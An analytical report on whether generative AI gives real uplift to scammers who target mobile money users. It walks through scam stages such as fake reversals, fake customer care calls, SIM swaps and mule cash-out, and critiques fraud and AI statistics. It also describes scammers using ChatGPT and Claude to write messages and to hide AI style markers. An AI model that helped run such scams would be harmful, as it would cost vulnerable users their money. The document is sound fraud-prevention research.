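# How much generative AI helps scammers who target mobile money users

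## Mobile money, the scams against its users, and the meaning of uplift

Mobile money lets people hold and send money through a mobile phone without a bank account. The phone number works as the account number, and a short PIN approves each payment. Across much of Africa and parts of Asia, people use it to pay builders and school fees and to send money to relatives in other towns. Fraudsters use it too, and much of what they do is social engineering, which means deceiving people into sending money or revealing a secret, without breaking into any system. AI software can now write fluent text and imitate voices, which may be making these scams worse. Testing this means knowing what a scammer needs at each step and how much of that the scammer could already get without AI.

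### How the accounts work

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone networks, counts a service as mobile money only if customers can send and receive payments through a phone, people without bank accounts can join, and customers can deposit and withdraw money at a network of physical places other than bank branches and cash machines (Storchi, 2026, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*). This definition excludes Apple Pay and Google Pay, which only offer another way to use an ordinary bank product.

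Customers deposit and withdraw cash in person through cash agents, who are people or shops that handle cash for the service. To deposit cash, a customer hands over notes, and the cash agent transfers the same amount of electronic balance to the customer's account. Withdrawals work the other way, and the cash agent earns a commission. The company that runs the service, often a phone network, is the operator. In Kenya the operator is Safaricom, whose M-PESA service started in 2007 and has 34 million customers, according to *Easy Come, Easy Go* (Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut, 2025).

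None of this needs a smartphone or an internet connection. On a basic phone, the customer dials a short code, picks from a text menu, types the recipient's number and the amount, and enters the PIN. A text message then confirms the payment. M-PESA also has a lookup that shows the recipient's full name and gives the sender a chance to cancel.

Mobile money arrives as soon as the customer confirms the payment, whereas bank transfers first go through clearing and settlement, according to GSMA's typology of mobile money fraud (2024). Operators can sometimes reverse a payment, and Safaricom has a service for reversing accidental ones, but only if the money is still in the recipient's account. A fraudster can prevent a reversal by withdrawing the cash from an agent before the victim calls the operator.

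Storchi counts 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, of which 593 million, about one in four, were used in a given month. The number of active accounts is the better guide to how many people are exposed, though it still counts accounts rather than people. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scam Messages in Ghana* (Salifu and Nantogmah, 2026) cites more than 84 million registered accounts in Ghana in June 2026, well over twice the population, compared with about 27 million active accounts six months earlier. Worldwide, mobile money users made 125 billion transactions in 2025, worth $2.1 trillion in total and about $17 each on average. The shares below are calculated from Storchi's regional totals.

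| Region | Registered accounts | Active in a month | Share of active accounts | Value moved in 2025 | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.2 billion | 341 million | 58% | $1.4 trillion | about two-thirds |
| South Asia | 473 million | 110 million | 19% | $304 billion | 14% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 455 million | 100 million | 17% | $277 billion | 13% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 58 million | 18 million | 3% | $39 billion | 2% |
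| Middle East and North Africa | 86 million | 17 million | 3% | $62 billion | 3% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 21 million | 6 million | 1% | $9 billion | under 1% |

East Africa has 193 million active mobile money accounts, about a third of the world's total. The average payment is small, and GSMA observes that losses per victim are low compared with bank fraud, so police may not think a case is worth much effort, and few victims pursue one to the end.

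### One theft, from the phone call to the cash

A case from Ghana shows how little equipment a scam can need. According to The Fourth Estate's *How Ankaful inmate masterminded mobile money fraud from prison cell* (2023), a lawyer living in Canada sent GH₵3,000 to a tiler in Ghana to pass on to a welder working on the lawyer's house. The tiler and the welder agreed to settle up the next day through a mobile money merchant. Early the next morning, a man called from an unknown number, addressed the tiler by his surname and asked whether he had sent the money. The tiler took him for the welder. When the caller asked for the money to go to a personal account instead, the tiler sent it there. Then the real welder called. The operator, MTN, told the tiler that someone had already withdrawn the money and that it could do nothing.

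The lawyer spent months posing as a land buyer to find out who was behind it, and traced it to an inmate of a maximum-security prison. The inmate used a phone registered to a woman, and the account that received the money was in another person's name. Nothing in the story involves AI.

A scammer first needs a number to call. Any number will do for a crude attempt, and scammers can guess one because networks issue numbers in sequence. A number is more useful when it comes with information about its owner. GSMA describes cash agents who sell details from their transaction books, and operator staff who look up which accounts hold large balances. The Fourth Estate does not explain how the caller in Ghana knew the tiler's name or that a payment was due, but the scam depended on that knowledge far more than on any skill with words.

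The scammer makes contact by text message, phone call or, for people with smartphones, a messaging app, and then tells the false story. If it works, the victim either sends the money, as the tiler did, or reveals a PIN or one-time code that the scammer uses to take it. In the first case, the payment looks like any other to the operator because the customer made it with the correct PIN.

The remaining step is cash-out, turning the stolen balance into cash or moving it beyond recovery. Scammers would be easy to find if they withdrew from accounts in their own names, so they need somebody else's. GSMA describes accounts that fraudsters open with lost, stolen or forged identity cards, often just to move money out quickly. Scammers can also use a money mule, a person whose account receives and passes on stolen money. Ghanaian officials told Smith and Aidoo (2025) that fraudsters can disperse stolen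 mobile money within an hour, while bank money can take days. They also said that many criminals now cash out through digital coins.

*We Even Borrowed Money From Our Neighbor* (2021) draws on interviews with 71 victims and 15 cash agents in Pakistan, and also breaks the frauds into steps, four in this case. The exact divisions matter less than the fact that a scam has to complete every step to make any money.

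### The stories scammers tell

In the "sent by mistake" scam, the victim receives a forged confirmation of a payment that never arrived, followed by a plea to send the money back. A Ghanaian user told MyJoyOnline, a news site, about a message showing GH₵780 received and three calls from an unknown number within minutes. She checked her balance and found nothing there. Forged M-PESA messages were the most common type in the survey by Doğan and colleagues, with 32 reports from 73 Kenyans. Some of them gave the new balance as "locked", presumably because the sender could not know the real figure. (GSMA uses "reversal fraud" for something else: a customer who buys goods and then has the payment reversed. Anyone comparing fraud statistics has to watch for this.)

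Fake customer care scams usually happen by phone. The caller claims to work for the operator, mentions a technical problem or an upgrade, and talks the victim into revealing a PIN or following menu prompts that actually send money.

Some scammers promise a fake prize or loan in return for a small fee or a code. A woman in Pakistan told The Express Tribune that a caller said she had won a lucky draw run by JazzCash, a mobile money service. She read out the code sent to her phone, and minutes later she had lost Rs25,000.

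Some scammers frighten people into sending money by claiming that a relative is in trouble. African Arguments' *Gone like it was nothing* opens with a Tanzanian mother who got a text message about her young son, a boarder at a school in Dar es Salaam. The sender wrote that he had collapsed while playing and needed money for treatment. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa* (Taylor and Robert, 2025) describes a gentler variant in Malawi, where many families have someone working in South Africa. The scammer claims that a driver is carrying a parcel from the relative and needs money to clear it at the border.

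A SIM swap moves the victim's phone number to a SIM card that the fraudster holds. Because the mobile money account is tied to that number, a fraudster who also has the PIN can empty it. The fraudster can also answer when the victim's bank calls to check a suspicious transfer. According to GSMA, the swap often starts with a fake customer care call to collect the PIN and identity details, so one theft can belong to several categories of fraud. The World Bank's *Fraud in Mobile Financial Services* (2017) reported that operators in Rwanda and Uganda already named SIM swaps and false promotions among their top customer-facing frauds.

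Scammers also target cash agents. GSMA describes impostors who visit an outlet posing as the operator's inspectors and copy customers' details. While the staff are distracted, they save their own number in the shop's phone under the operator's name, so their next call seems to come from the operator.

### What uplift means

A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes, translates and converses. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites documented cases in which scammers cloned the voices of executives or family members to get money from victims, and adds that many tools for faking content are free or cheap and need no technical skill. GSMA's *Fraud and scams safety report* (2025) asserts more broadly that AI lets organised criminals carry out social engineering at scale.

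The usual word for how much the tools add is uplift. Here it means the difference between what a scammer achieves with an AI tool and what the same scammer would achieve with the best alternative. Others use the word more loosely. In AI safety research, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it refers to an increase in human capability from access to AI, with a particular interest in whether the increase creates or amplifies risk. The comparison also varies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one definition that compares people who have a model with people who don't, and another that counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

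The stricter comparison is more useful for scams because scammers already have good alternatives to generative AI. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2015, years before ChatGPT, that prisoners in Kenya were using smuggled phones to text thousands of numbers in the hope that somebody would fall for a scam. In rural areas, one of the more believable stories was a plea for money to get a snake-bitten child to hospital.

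A hypothetical prisoner of this kind texts 10,000 numbers with a story copied from a cellmate, and ten people pay. The next month the prisoner has a chatbot write the story and texts another 10,000 numbers, and again ten people pay. Police who search the phone will find the chatbot's text, and a newspaper can accurately report a scam that used AI, but the uplift is zero, or slightly below zero if the prisoner wasted an evening getting the chatbot to cooperate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also includes this possibility for cyberattacks, expressing uplift as a ratio to the risk without AI. A language model supplied some of the estimates, and some of those showed little or no gain, or occasionally a loss because the tool itself slowed the attacker down. These are a model's guesses, not measurements, but the same reasoning applies to scams.

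A chatbot could change this example in three ways. First, it could answer the replies, so that the job takes one day instead of five while ten people in 10,000 still pay. This is uplift in the form of a lower cost per attempt. Second, the work could take just as long, but 15 people could pay instead of ten. This would raise the payment rate, the share of people contacted who send money or reveal a secret, from 0.10% to 0.15%. People who only click or reply do not count towards this rate, so experiments that report only clicks do not measure it. Third, the chatbot could let somebody abroad who knows no Swahili run the scam. Entry by a new person counts as uplift only if the newcomer had no affordable alternative, such as a free translation service or a partner who speaks the language.

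These forms of uplift have different observable effects. Cheaper attempts should lead to more messages, and possibly to a smaller share of recipients paying as users grow wary. More convincing stories should produce more victims per message. New entrants should change who the fraudsters are and where they operate. Total losses could rise in all of these cases, or simply because more people have accounts, so we can't identify the cause from total losses alone.

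The answer also depends on the scammer. Someone who has run these scams in Twi, a major Ghanaian language, for ten years may gain nothing from a model that would let a beginner start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that studies specify the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative. For mobile money, a properly stated question might be how much more often targets pay scammers who write no Chichewa when the scammers use a given chatbot instead of free translation software. Reports of real incidents seldom contain enough information to answer such a question. Mai (2026) points out in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that they rarely even specify which AI model the criminals used.

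### Which stages a model can reach

A model that produces text or speech can only change the parts of a scam that consist of text or speech.

| Stage | What a text or voice model could change | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining numbers | Little, beyond sorting a list | The list, or an insider willing to sell it |
| Making contact | Many versions of a message; automated calls and replies | SIM cards, airtime |
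| Telling the false story | Fluent wording in a language the scammer does not write; long conversations; a familiar voice | Private facts about the victim; a recording of the right person |
| Getting payment or a secret | Patient answers to the victim's doubts | A way round the operator's own checks |
| Cash-out | Messages to recruit money mules | Accounts in other people's names; a cash agent who pays out |

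Generative AI can probably improve the opening message less than that message's prominence suggests. The scam messages that Salifu and Nantogmah collected in Ghana averaged about 126 characters, and a scammer who has received one can copy it in a minute. Local knowledge is harder to get. The Malawian messages in Taylor and Robert's collection mention a real government cash-transfer programme, a former president's charitable foundation and the drivers who bring parcels up from Johannesburg. A model may be able to supply some of these details, but a scammer who lives there already knows them all and hears about new ones.

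More of the labour comes after the victim replies than before. One person can hold only a limited number of conversations in a day, but an AI agent (software built on a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself) could in principle hold far more. The cost per attempt might therefore fall further at this stage than for the first message.

Voice cloning helps in fewer scams. It is useful when the victim knows the voice being imitated, which mainly happens when the scammer poses as a relative in trouble. The scammer then needs a recording of that relative and has to know whom to call. Cloning adds little to a fake customer care call, because the victim expects a stranger. In the Ghana case, the tiler had been in touch with the welder for a day at most, so the caller's own voice was good enough.

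A model can also give advice, in principle about any stage of a scam. Mai tested this with romance scams, identity theft and chief executive impersonation, and found that text models gave limited practical help when the user made no advanced attempt to bypass their safeguards. Those frauds differ from the ones covered here, and a determined user might get more help. Even with advice about cash-out, a scammer would still need to find an account.

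The need for accounts to receive the money can cancel gains made earlier in the scam. MTN told The Fourth Estate that it blocks any account involved in suspicious activity while it investigates. Suppose a scammer has enough borrowed accounts to receive ten payments before the operator blocks them. If texting already brought in ten payments, a chatbot that doubles the number of people willing to pay adds nothing until the scammer finds more accounts. If the scammer has plenty of accounts but too little time, the same chatbot could nearly double the takings. Image generators might make it easier to forge the identity cards used to open such accounts, but fraudsters were already forging and stealing cards for this purpose, and a text or voice model does not help them do either.

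## Measuring how much mobile money fraud there is

Any estimate of what AI adds to mobile money fraud has to start from how much fraud there already is. Surveys of users, surveys of operators, regulators' counts and police records count different things, and their figures can differ widely. In Tanzania, official crime statistics put customers' losses to fraud at about $2 million in 2024, while a survey of users the following year implies about $80 million.

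### What users report

The best recent estimates come from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research non-profit. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues describe the method in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (2025). Interviewers stop people at markets and question adults who have used mobile money, mobile banking or a cash agent in the past 12 months. They aim for 1,000 interviews in each country, half with women and half in cities. They ask each person whether anyone has tried to trick them into sharing personal financial information or approving a transaction, which is roughly what social engineering means here. The figures below come from the Kenya survey, the same team's *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (2025), IPA's *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) and IPA's *Bangladesh 2025 Financial Consumer Protection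 Survey* (2026).

| Country | Met a fraud attempt in the past 12 months | Lost money to fraud in the past 12 months | Median loss | Implied national loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 70% | 14% | $19 | $280 million |
| Uganda | 61% | 9% | $22 | $106 million |
| Tanzania | 86% | 6% | $24 | $80 million |
| Bangladesh | 21% | 6% | $17 | $60 million |

The last column multiplies the average loss per person interviewed, including people who lost nothing, by the number of users in the country. For Kenya, that is $9.08 times 30.8 million people. In the Philippines, IPA's *Philippines 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) found that 18% of respondents had encountered a fraud attempt and 8% had lost money.

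The share of users who lost money is more useful than the share who reported an attempt, because reports of attempts depend on what people notice and remember. Four times as many users reported an attempt in Tanzania as in Bangladesh, yet 6% lost money in both countries. The share who reported an attempt also counts somebody who gets one scam text a year the same as somebody who gets one a day. If Tanzanian scammers used AI to double their output, the 86% of users there who reported an attempt would barely change. Asking how often people encounter attempts works better. In Tanzania, 67% of those asked said they typically encountered attempts more than once a month, compared with 37% in both Kenya and Uganda.

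These figures don't show what share of scam attempts end in payment. Kenyans typically reported about one attempt a month. For every 100 users, that is roughly 840 remembered attempts a year and 14 victims, or one victim per 60 attempts. The same calculation for Tanzania, where people reported two or three attempts a month, gives about one victim per 430 attempts. People forget most of the messages they ignore, so the true rate per message must be lower than either figure, by an unknown amount.

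The median also doesn't show how large the worst losses are. Dividing Kenya's $9.08 by the 14% who lost money gives about $65 per victim over the year, more than three times the median loss. Some people lost money more than once, but a few large losses probably account for most of the gap. In Uganda, even the median loss of $22 equals 23% of the median monthly household income in the areas surveyed.

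The national totals are rough estimates. Half of the Kenyan respondents lived in cities, compared with a quarter of users nationally, and city dwellers were more likely to have lost money. The same was true in Uganda, so the urban skew probably makes both totals too high. In Bangladesh, rural users were more likely to be victims, which would make the total too low. Blackmon and colleagues state that neither of their samples represents the country's users, but *Fraud in Digital Finance*, by the financial inclusion research group CGAP, attributes the 23% to "an IPA national survey".

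The totals also include more than mobile money scams. In Kenya, 6% of respondents had lost money to fraudulent finance apps on smartphones, so these apps could account for up to six of the 14 percentage points. In each of the other three countries in the table, 3% of respondents had lost money to such apps.

Other victims are missing from the survey data. Two-thirds of the Kenyan victims said they felt embarrassed or ashamed, and presumably some others who felt that way did not tell the interviewer. The survey also excluded people who had given up on digital payments more than a year earlier. Some of them may have left after being defrauded. The Daily Star's *One in 10 MFS users victims of fraud*, about an earlier survey in Bangladesh, reports that about 95% of victims whose complaints the company settled within a day kept using the service, while those whose complaints nobody looked into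 left permanently.

For measuring uplift, the size of the sample matters as much as its make-up. If IPA repeated the Kenyan survey with another 1,000 people, the share who lost money could differ by about three percentage points by chance alone, which is about a fifth of the 14%. The difference could be larger because the interviews cluster in a limited number of markets. Two surveys of this size might therefore miss hundreds of thousands of extra Kenyan victims a year created by AI.

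IPA also ran an earlier round in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Between the two rounds, the share of users who had faced a fraud attempt within a year went from 69% to 70% in Kenya, from 49% to 61% in Uganda and from 14% to 21% in Bangladesh. This comparison is a weak test of AI's effect, because IPA did the earlier interviews in Kenya and Uganda by phone, and people who are wary of scams may not answer a call from an unknown number. Scammers in all three countries could also use the same chatbots, so the arrival of chatbots alone would not explain why the share rose in Uganda but barely changed in Kenya, although Kenya's share was already high.

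### How a changed question can look like a crime wave

Kenya also has an official household survey, FinAccess. In its 2019 round, 8.4% of mobile money users had lost funds from their accounts, according to *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey Report* by Blackmon, Mazer and Warren. Phone or text message fraud caused 70% of those cases, so it affected about 6% of users. For the 2021 round, the headline of The Standard's *Nearly half of mobile money users have lost cash* put the share who had lost money at nearly half. For the 2024 round, the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* gave 9.8%.

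A change in the question, or in which answers counted as a loss, is a much more likely explanation for the enormous rise and fall in these three numbers than a real surge in losses.

Even the 9.8% includes losses that were not fraud. Kenyans.co.ke's *KNBS Report Outlines 7 Ways Kenyans Lost Money in 2024* lists the causes, and the most common was sending money to the wrong person by accident, at 70%. (The article gives the figure as 70% of Kenyans, but this can only mean 70% of those who lost money.) Of those who lost money, 19% blamed fraud inside the company providing the service, and 15% blamed reversals. On these figures, only about 3% of users lost money without citing an accidental transfer, which is much lower than IPA's 14% for fraud the following year. IPA surveyed a larger share of city dwellers and counted fake apps, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

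The credit-reporting company TransUnion surveyed Kenyans in late 2024, and 11% said they had lost money to scammers, according to allAfrica's *82pc of Kenyans Targeted By Fraud in Late 2024*. The survey covered emails, websites and social media posts as well as calls and texts, so the figure is not limited to mobile money fraud.

There is less evidence for Ghana and Nigeria. IPA's *Financial Consumer Protection Surveys* page lists Nigeria but not Ghana. IPA summarised its Nigerian results by saying that nearly one in four users had faced hidden fees or fraud in the past year, which combines two different problems. The World Bank's Global Findex, a survey of adults around the world, does cover Ghana. MyJoyOnline reports from it that about 48% had not received a scam call or text message, and that Ghana, Gabon and Senegal stood out for both high exposure and a high tendency to send money.

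### What operators and regulators can count

In GSMA's survey of mobile money providers, the figures of 90% for identity fraud and 88% for social engineering are shares of providers, not of users or losses. They support the claim that nearly every operator has to deal with both problems, but they don't measure how much fraud there is. An operator with a dozen cases counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, and both percentages could stay the same even if every operator's caseload doubled next year.

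Operators could in principle measure fraud much better, since they hold a record of every payment. But they can seldom tell which payments went to scammers unless somebody complains, and most people don't. Only 32% of Kenyans, 22% of Ugandans and 12% of Tanzanians in IPA's surveys had formally reported the last scam attempt they encountered. Victims have more reason to complain than people who weren't fooled, but even in Kenya only about half of victims sought redress, and most of those who did were unhappy with the outcome.

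Regulators' counts have the same problem. Tanzania's communications regulator recorded 13,837 mobile money fraud attempts in June 2025 and 12,475 in September, according to the Daily News' *Tanzania records 10pc decline in mobile money fraud*. If these are monthly totals, they imply about 160,000 attempts a year. IPA's survey implies that about 18 million Tanzanians faced at least one attempt. At that rate, the regulator recorded fewer than one attempt for every hundred people targeted. The newspaper presents the 10% fall as a success against fraud, and it may be, but a small drop in people's willingness to report would produce the same fall. A few months earlier, the same regulator reported a 33% rise in fraud attempts on mobile networks between December 2024 and March 2025, according to the technology news site TechRound.

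The Central Bank of Kenya's count of bank fraud rose much more steeply. allAfrica's *Digital Fraud* (2026) reports that cases rose from 173 in 2023 to 353 in 2024, and losses from about KSh412.5 million to KSh1.59 billion. The count covers fraud at banks, including mobile banking, which requires a bank account, but not thefts from M-PESA accounts themselves. The average loss in 2024 was about KSh4.5 million, or $35,000, compared with IPA's median of $19. The two sources barely overlap, so we can learn very little from the increase about people who lose a day's wages to a phone scam.

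### What reaches the police

The $2 million figure for Tanzania, which TechRound attributes to official crime statistics, covers bank transfers and cash machines as well as mobile money. If 6% of Tanzania's 21 million users lost money in a year, as in IPA's sample, there were about 1.3 million victims. That works out to about $1.60 per victim, but the median victim in the survey lost $24. Even if the survey-based estimate of total losses were several times too high, the official figure would still be far too low to represent all losses.

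A survey across 32 districts in Bangladesh found that 6.3% of people with personal accounts had experienced fraud or scams, close to IPA's 6%. Only 7.6% of those affected went to the police, according to the Daily Observer (2026). At that rate, each police report represents about 13 victims. If a public campaign raised reporting to 15%, the number of police cases would roughly double even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

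Kenya's government published a more detailed review in August 2026. Its cybercrime coordination committee examined 102 reported computer fraud cases from February to July, and mobile money was the payment method or destination in 51 of them, according to allAfrica's *Mobile Money Features in Half of Reported Fraud Cases* (2026). The committee classified only 19 cases as mobile money fraud, though this was still the largest category, ahead of investment and foreign exchange schemes with 16 and cryptocurrency schemes with 12. In many of the other cases, mobile money was just how the victim paid or where the money went. The committee also counted 23 cases with signs of telecom or SIM card involvement, which may overlap with the other categories.

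The number of cases rose during the review, with 70 of the 102 falling between May and July. IPA's survey implies about two million Kenyan victims in any six months, or roughly 20,000 for each case the committee examined. With so few cases, a slightly more active reporting desk could account for the rise. The review is better evidence about where stolen money goes. Even frauds that start outside M-PESA often end up using it, so controls on receiving accounts could help against other frauds as well as mobile money scams. The authorities asked for fraud data to be classified more consistently.

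### The 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards

Some widely repeated figures don't measure what they appear to. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) states that SIM swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327% in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards issued and an estimated $3.8 million stolen from mobile wallets. Its footnote cites a story by the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM.

That story, which also appeared as allAfrica's *Safaricom SIM Swap Fraud Investigations Up 327pc* (2025), reports a 327% rise in Safaricom's own SIM swap fraud investigations, from 11 to 47. It does not mention 123,000 SIM cards or $3.8 million.

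Safaricom's other figures make 123,000 look implausible. The company said it handled about 28,000 SIM swaps a day and that about 40 in every 750,000 were malicious, according to The Star's *Safaricom cuts SIM swap fraud to 40 in every 750,000 swaps* (2024). That comes to around 550 malicious swaps a year. Safaricom has an interest in a low number and can count only the malicious swaps it finds out about, but for 123,000 to be right, it would have to be missing more than 99% of them.

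The number probably comes from an older and different crime. In February 2023, Kenyan police announced the arrest of eight men over a fraud against Fuliza, the overdraft service attached to M-PESA. According to ITWeb Africa's *Kenyan authorities uncover major mobile money fraud* (2023), more than 123,000 new SIM cards had been used to sign up for Fuliza and take out loans since January 2022. Abuya (2023), in *Scammers Breached National Registration Bureau to Fraudulently Register SIM Cards*, reports losses of almost KSh500 million (about $3.8 million at 130 shillings to the dollar). INTERPOL does not cite this case, so the connection is an inference, but both numbers match, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

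If the inference is right, INTERPOL's sentence combines one company's 47 investigations in 2025 with a loan fraud that came to light in 2022. The suspects in the loan fraud registered new SIM cards under false identities rather than taking over existing numbers, and the money came from the lender, not from customers' wallets. The press has since repeated INTERPOL's version. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* (2026) says that criminals took the money by hijacking victims' phone numbers.

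### The doubling of losses across Africa

A more influential claim in the same INTERPOL report is that reported losses to cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The report attributes the increase in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen login details and automated social engineering. If correct, this would be some of the best available evidence that AI is making fraud worse.

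INTERPOL's footnote cites Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, and Microsoft's announcements credit a report from the World Economic Forum. The Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* gives the numbers as the results of Serengeti (2024) and Serengeti 2.0 (2025), two police operations that INTERPOL helped to coordinate across 19 African countries.

| | INTERPOL's figure for Africa | Total for the police operation |
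|---|---|---|
| Losses, 2024 | $192 million | $192,976,558 |
| Losses, 2025 | $484 million | $484,965,199 |
| Victims, 2024 | 35,000 | 35,224 |
| Victims, 2025 | 87,000 | 87,858 |

All four figures match once the last digits are dropped. Rounding would have given $193 million, $485 million and 88,000, so someone seems to have truncated the numbers instead. The Forum names INTERPOL as its source, so the figures started at INTERPOL and came back to it through the Forum and Microsoft, without the label that tied them to two particular operations.

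The loss total for an operation depends on which criminal groups the police pursue, how many investigators they have and how much evidence they can gather. Arrests rose from 1,006 in the first operation to 1,209 in the second, and the number of private companies helping rose from seven to nine. The Forum includes the totals in its account of how much more the second operation achieved. A larger total can mean that the police caught bigger criminals, and some of the losses may have built up over years before the arrests.

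INTERPOL attributed about $300 million of the Serengeti 2.0 losses to a single investment fraud in Zambia. Without that case, the second total is about $185 million, slightly less than the first. The Zambian fraud belongs in any account of the harm, but one large scheme cannot show that scams in general became more common or more successful between 2024 and 2025. They may well have, but these figures don't establish an increase, so they can't be used as evidence that AI caused one.

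They are no better as a measure of the overall level. INTERPOL acknowledges that under-reporting makes national data inconsistent, and it puts the direct economic damage from cybercrime in Africa at $5 billion or more, over ten times the reported losses. IPA's surveys imply that users in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania alone lose about $466 million a year to fraud, nearly as much as the Serengeti 2.0 total for 19 countries, even with the Zambian scheme included.

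## Checking claims that AI is behind the fraud

Total losses can't show whether AI contributed to a fraud, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have caught scammers using their language models, mostly to translate and write messages for investment, job and romance scams. None of the cases they describe clearly ties a language model to theft from a mobile money account, though one comes close. Two INTERPOL statistics don't measure what they appear to: that AI is involved in 55% of African cybercrime cases, and that AI-assisted fraud is 4.5 times more profitable.

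### What would show that a scammer used AI

The best evidence that a scam used AI is a match between an AI company's account logs and a message that somebody received. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes such a match. Scammers sent a text message offering easy work to a batch of British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator, and the company could link the text to the ChatGPT accounts that had generated it. The next message in the scam, on WhatsApp, did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Somebody who received both messages probably could not have told which one came from ChatGPT.

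A seized phone can provide the same kind of match if its chat history contains text that victims received. A chatbot app on the phone is much weaker evidence, because many people who aren't scammers have one too. A confession can explain how the scammer used the tool, but suspects may exaggerate or know only their own part of the operation. To check a suspected voice clone, forensic analysts need a recording of the call, and few people record short calls from strangers.

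Any of this evidence would show only that the scammer used AI. To connect the tool to a theft, investigators would also need to show that the person who received the message paid. Even then, they wouldn't know how much AI had helped the scammer.

Fluent text is the most common reason for suspecting AI, but fluency alone doesn't prove that a model wrote the message. Some scammers do use models to write fluently. In a recruitment scam in Eastern Europe, they had Claude rewrite poor English to read like a native speaker's (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models*, 2025). But a Ghanaian writing in Twi or a Kenyan writing in Swahili doesn't need that help, and anyone can copy the wording of a mobile money operator's real payment confirmation.

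Suppose a model wrote 10 out of 100 scam messages and people wrote the other 90. All 10 of the model's messages are fluent, but so are 60 of the messages people wrote. Only one in seven of the fluent messages then came from the model.

Stylistic habits aren't a reliable way to tell whether AI wrote a message. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that scammers, probably in Cambodia, told ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its output because many readers treat them as a sign of AI. Texts as short as the Ghanaian scam messages also leave little room for such habits.

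### The 55% of cases

INTERPOL's Africa report states that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI "in some capacity, 47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". The 55% is almost certainly the share of survey respondents who chose the top two of five answers, not a share of cases. "Occasionally" can describe how often a police force sees AI, but not a single case, which either involves AI or doesn't. The chart beside the claim also lists "rarely", "never" and "not sure" as answers.

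The number of respondents fits this reading. INTERPOL surveyed 49 countries, and 36 answered. Seventeen of the 36 is 47%, and three is 8%. The combined 20 countries are 56%, but adding the two rounded percentages gives 55%. INTERPOL doesn't give the counts, so this is an inference.

The share of cases that involved AI could be much lower than the share of countries that had seen some. Suppose every country had the same number of cases, and that AI featured in 2% of cases in the 17 "occasional" countries, 30% in the three "frequent" ones, and none in the rest. AI would then have featured in about 3% of all cases. If the shares were 20% and 60% instead, the overall share would be about 14%. Nobody can work out the real figure from the survey, because each respondent decided what "occasionally" meant.

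INTERPOL (2026) worded the claim more strongly in a press release, which said AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". This suggests that the crimes depended on AI. The report itself calls the 55% a dramatic increase from previous years, but gives no earlier figure beside it.

The respondents were also poorly placed to judge whether scammers had used AI. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 94% of agencies said they lacked enough forensic tools. INTERPOL says most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated content. An untrained officer might miss text written by a chatbot, or might blame AI for any message without spelling mistakes, so the survey could understate or overstate how often scammers use AI.

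It is even less informative about mobile money. "Cybercrime" here includes ransomware, data breaches and sextortion (threatening to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay). Online scams made up 17% of the reported cases, and identity theft and financial fraud another 14%. East Africa, where many mobile money users live, had the lowest response rate of the four regions, at 56%.

The report is also imprecise about AI elsewhere. Its chapter on AI describes PromptLock, which uses a language model to write ransomware code, as an emerging strain, but according to a later chapter, it "remains a concept created in academia".

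### The 4.5-times figure

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) states that AI-enabled fraud schemes are "estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" than others. Its footnote cites Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis compared scam operations whose cryptocurrency wallets had visible links to sellers of AI tools with operations whose wallets had none. The linked operations took in an average of $3.2 million each and the others $719,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

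These amounts are revenue, so "profitable" is the wrong word. The comparison leaves out what scam compounds pay for staff, buildings and money laundering.

The two groups also differ in much more than AI use. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports Chainalysis's finding that the AI-linked operations handled 35.1 transfers a day, about nine times the 3.89 handled by the others. A compound with 50 workers is more likely to buy face-swapping software than two people in a flat, and it would take in more money even if the software never worked. A busy operation also makes more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one going to an AI seller.

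The comparison doesn't include the number of people contacted, so it can't show whether the scammers reached more people or whether a larger share of them paid. The Next Web nevertheless interprets the numbers as the same operation "reaching more people and converting more of them". Nine times the transfers for 4.5 times the revenue means that each transfer brought in about half as much, if the operations in both groups ran for equally long.

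Some of the operations in the "without AI" group probably used AI too, since cryptocurrency records don't show when a scammer uses a free chatbot or pays for one with a bank card. If AI does raise revenue, these missed cases would make the measured gap smaller than the true one, while the difference in size between the groups would make it larger. We can't tell how much of the 4.5 would remain after correcting for both.

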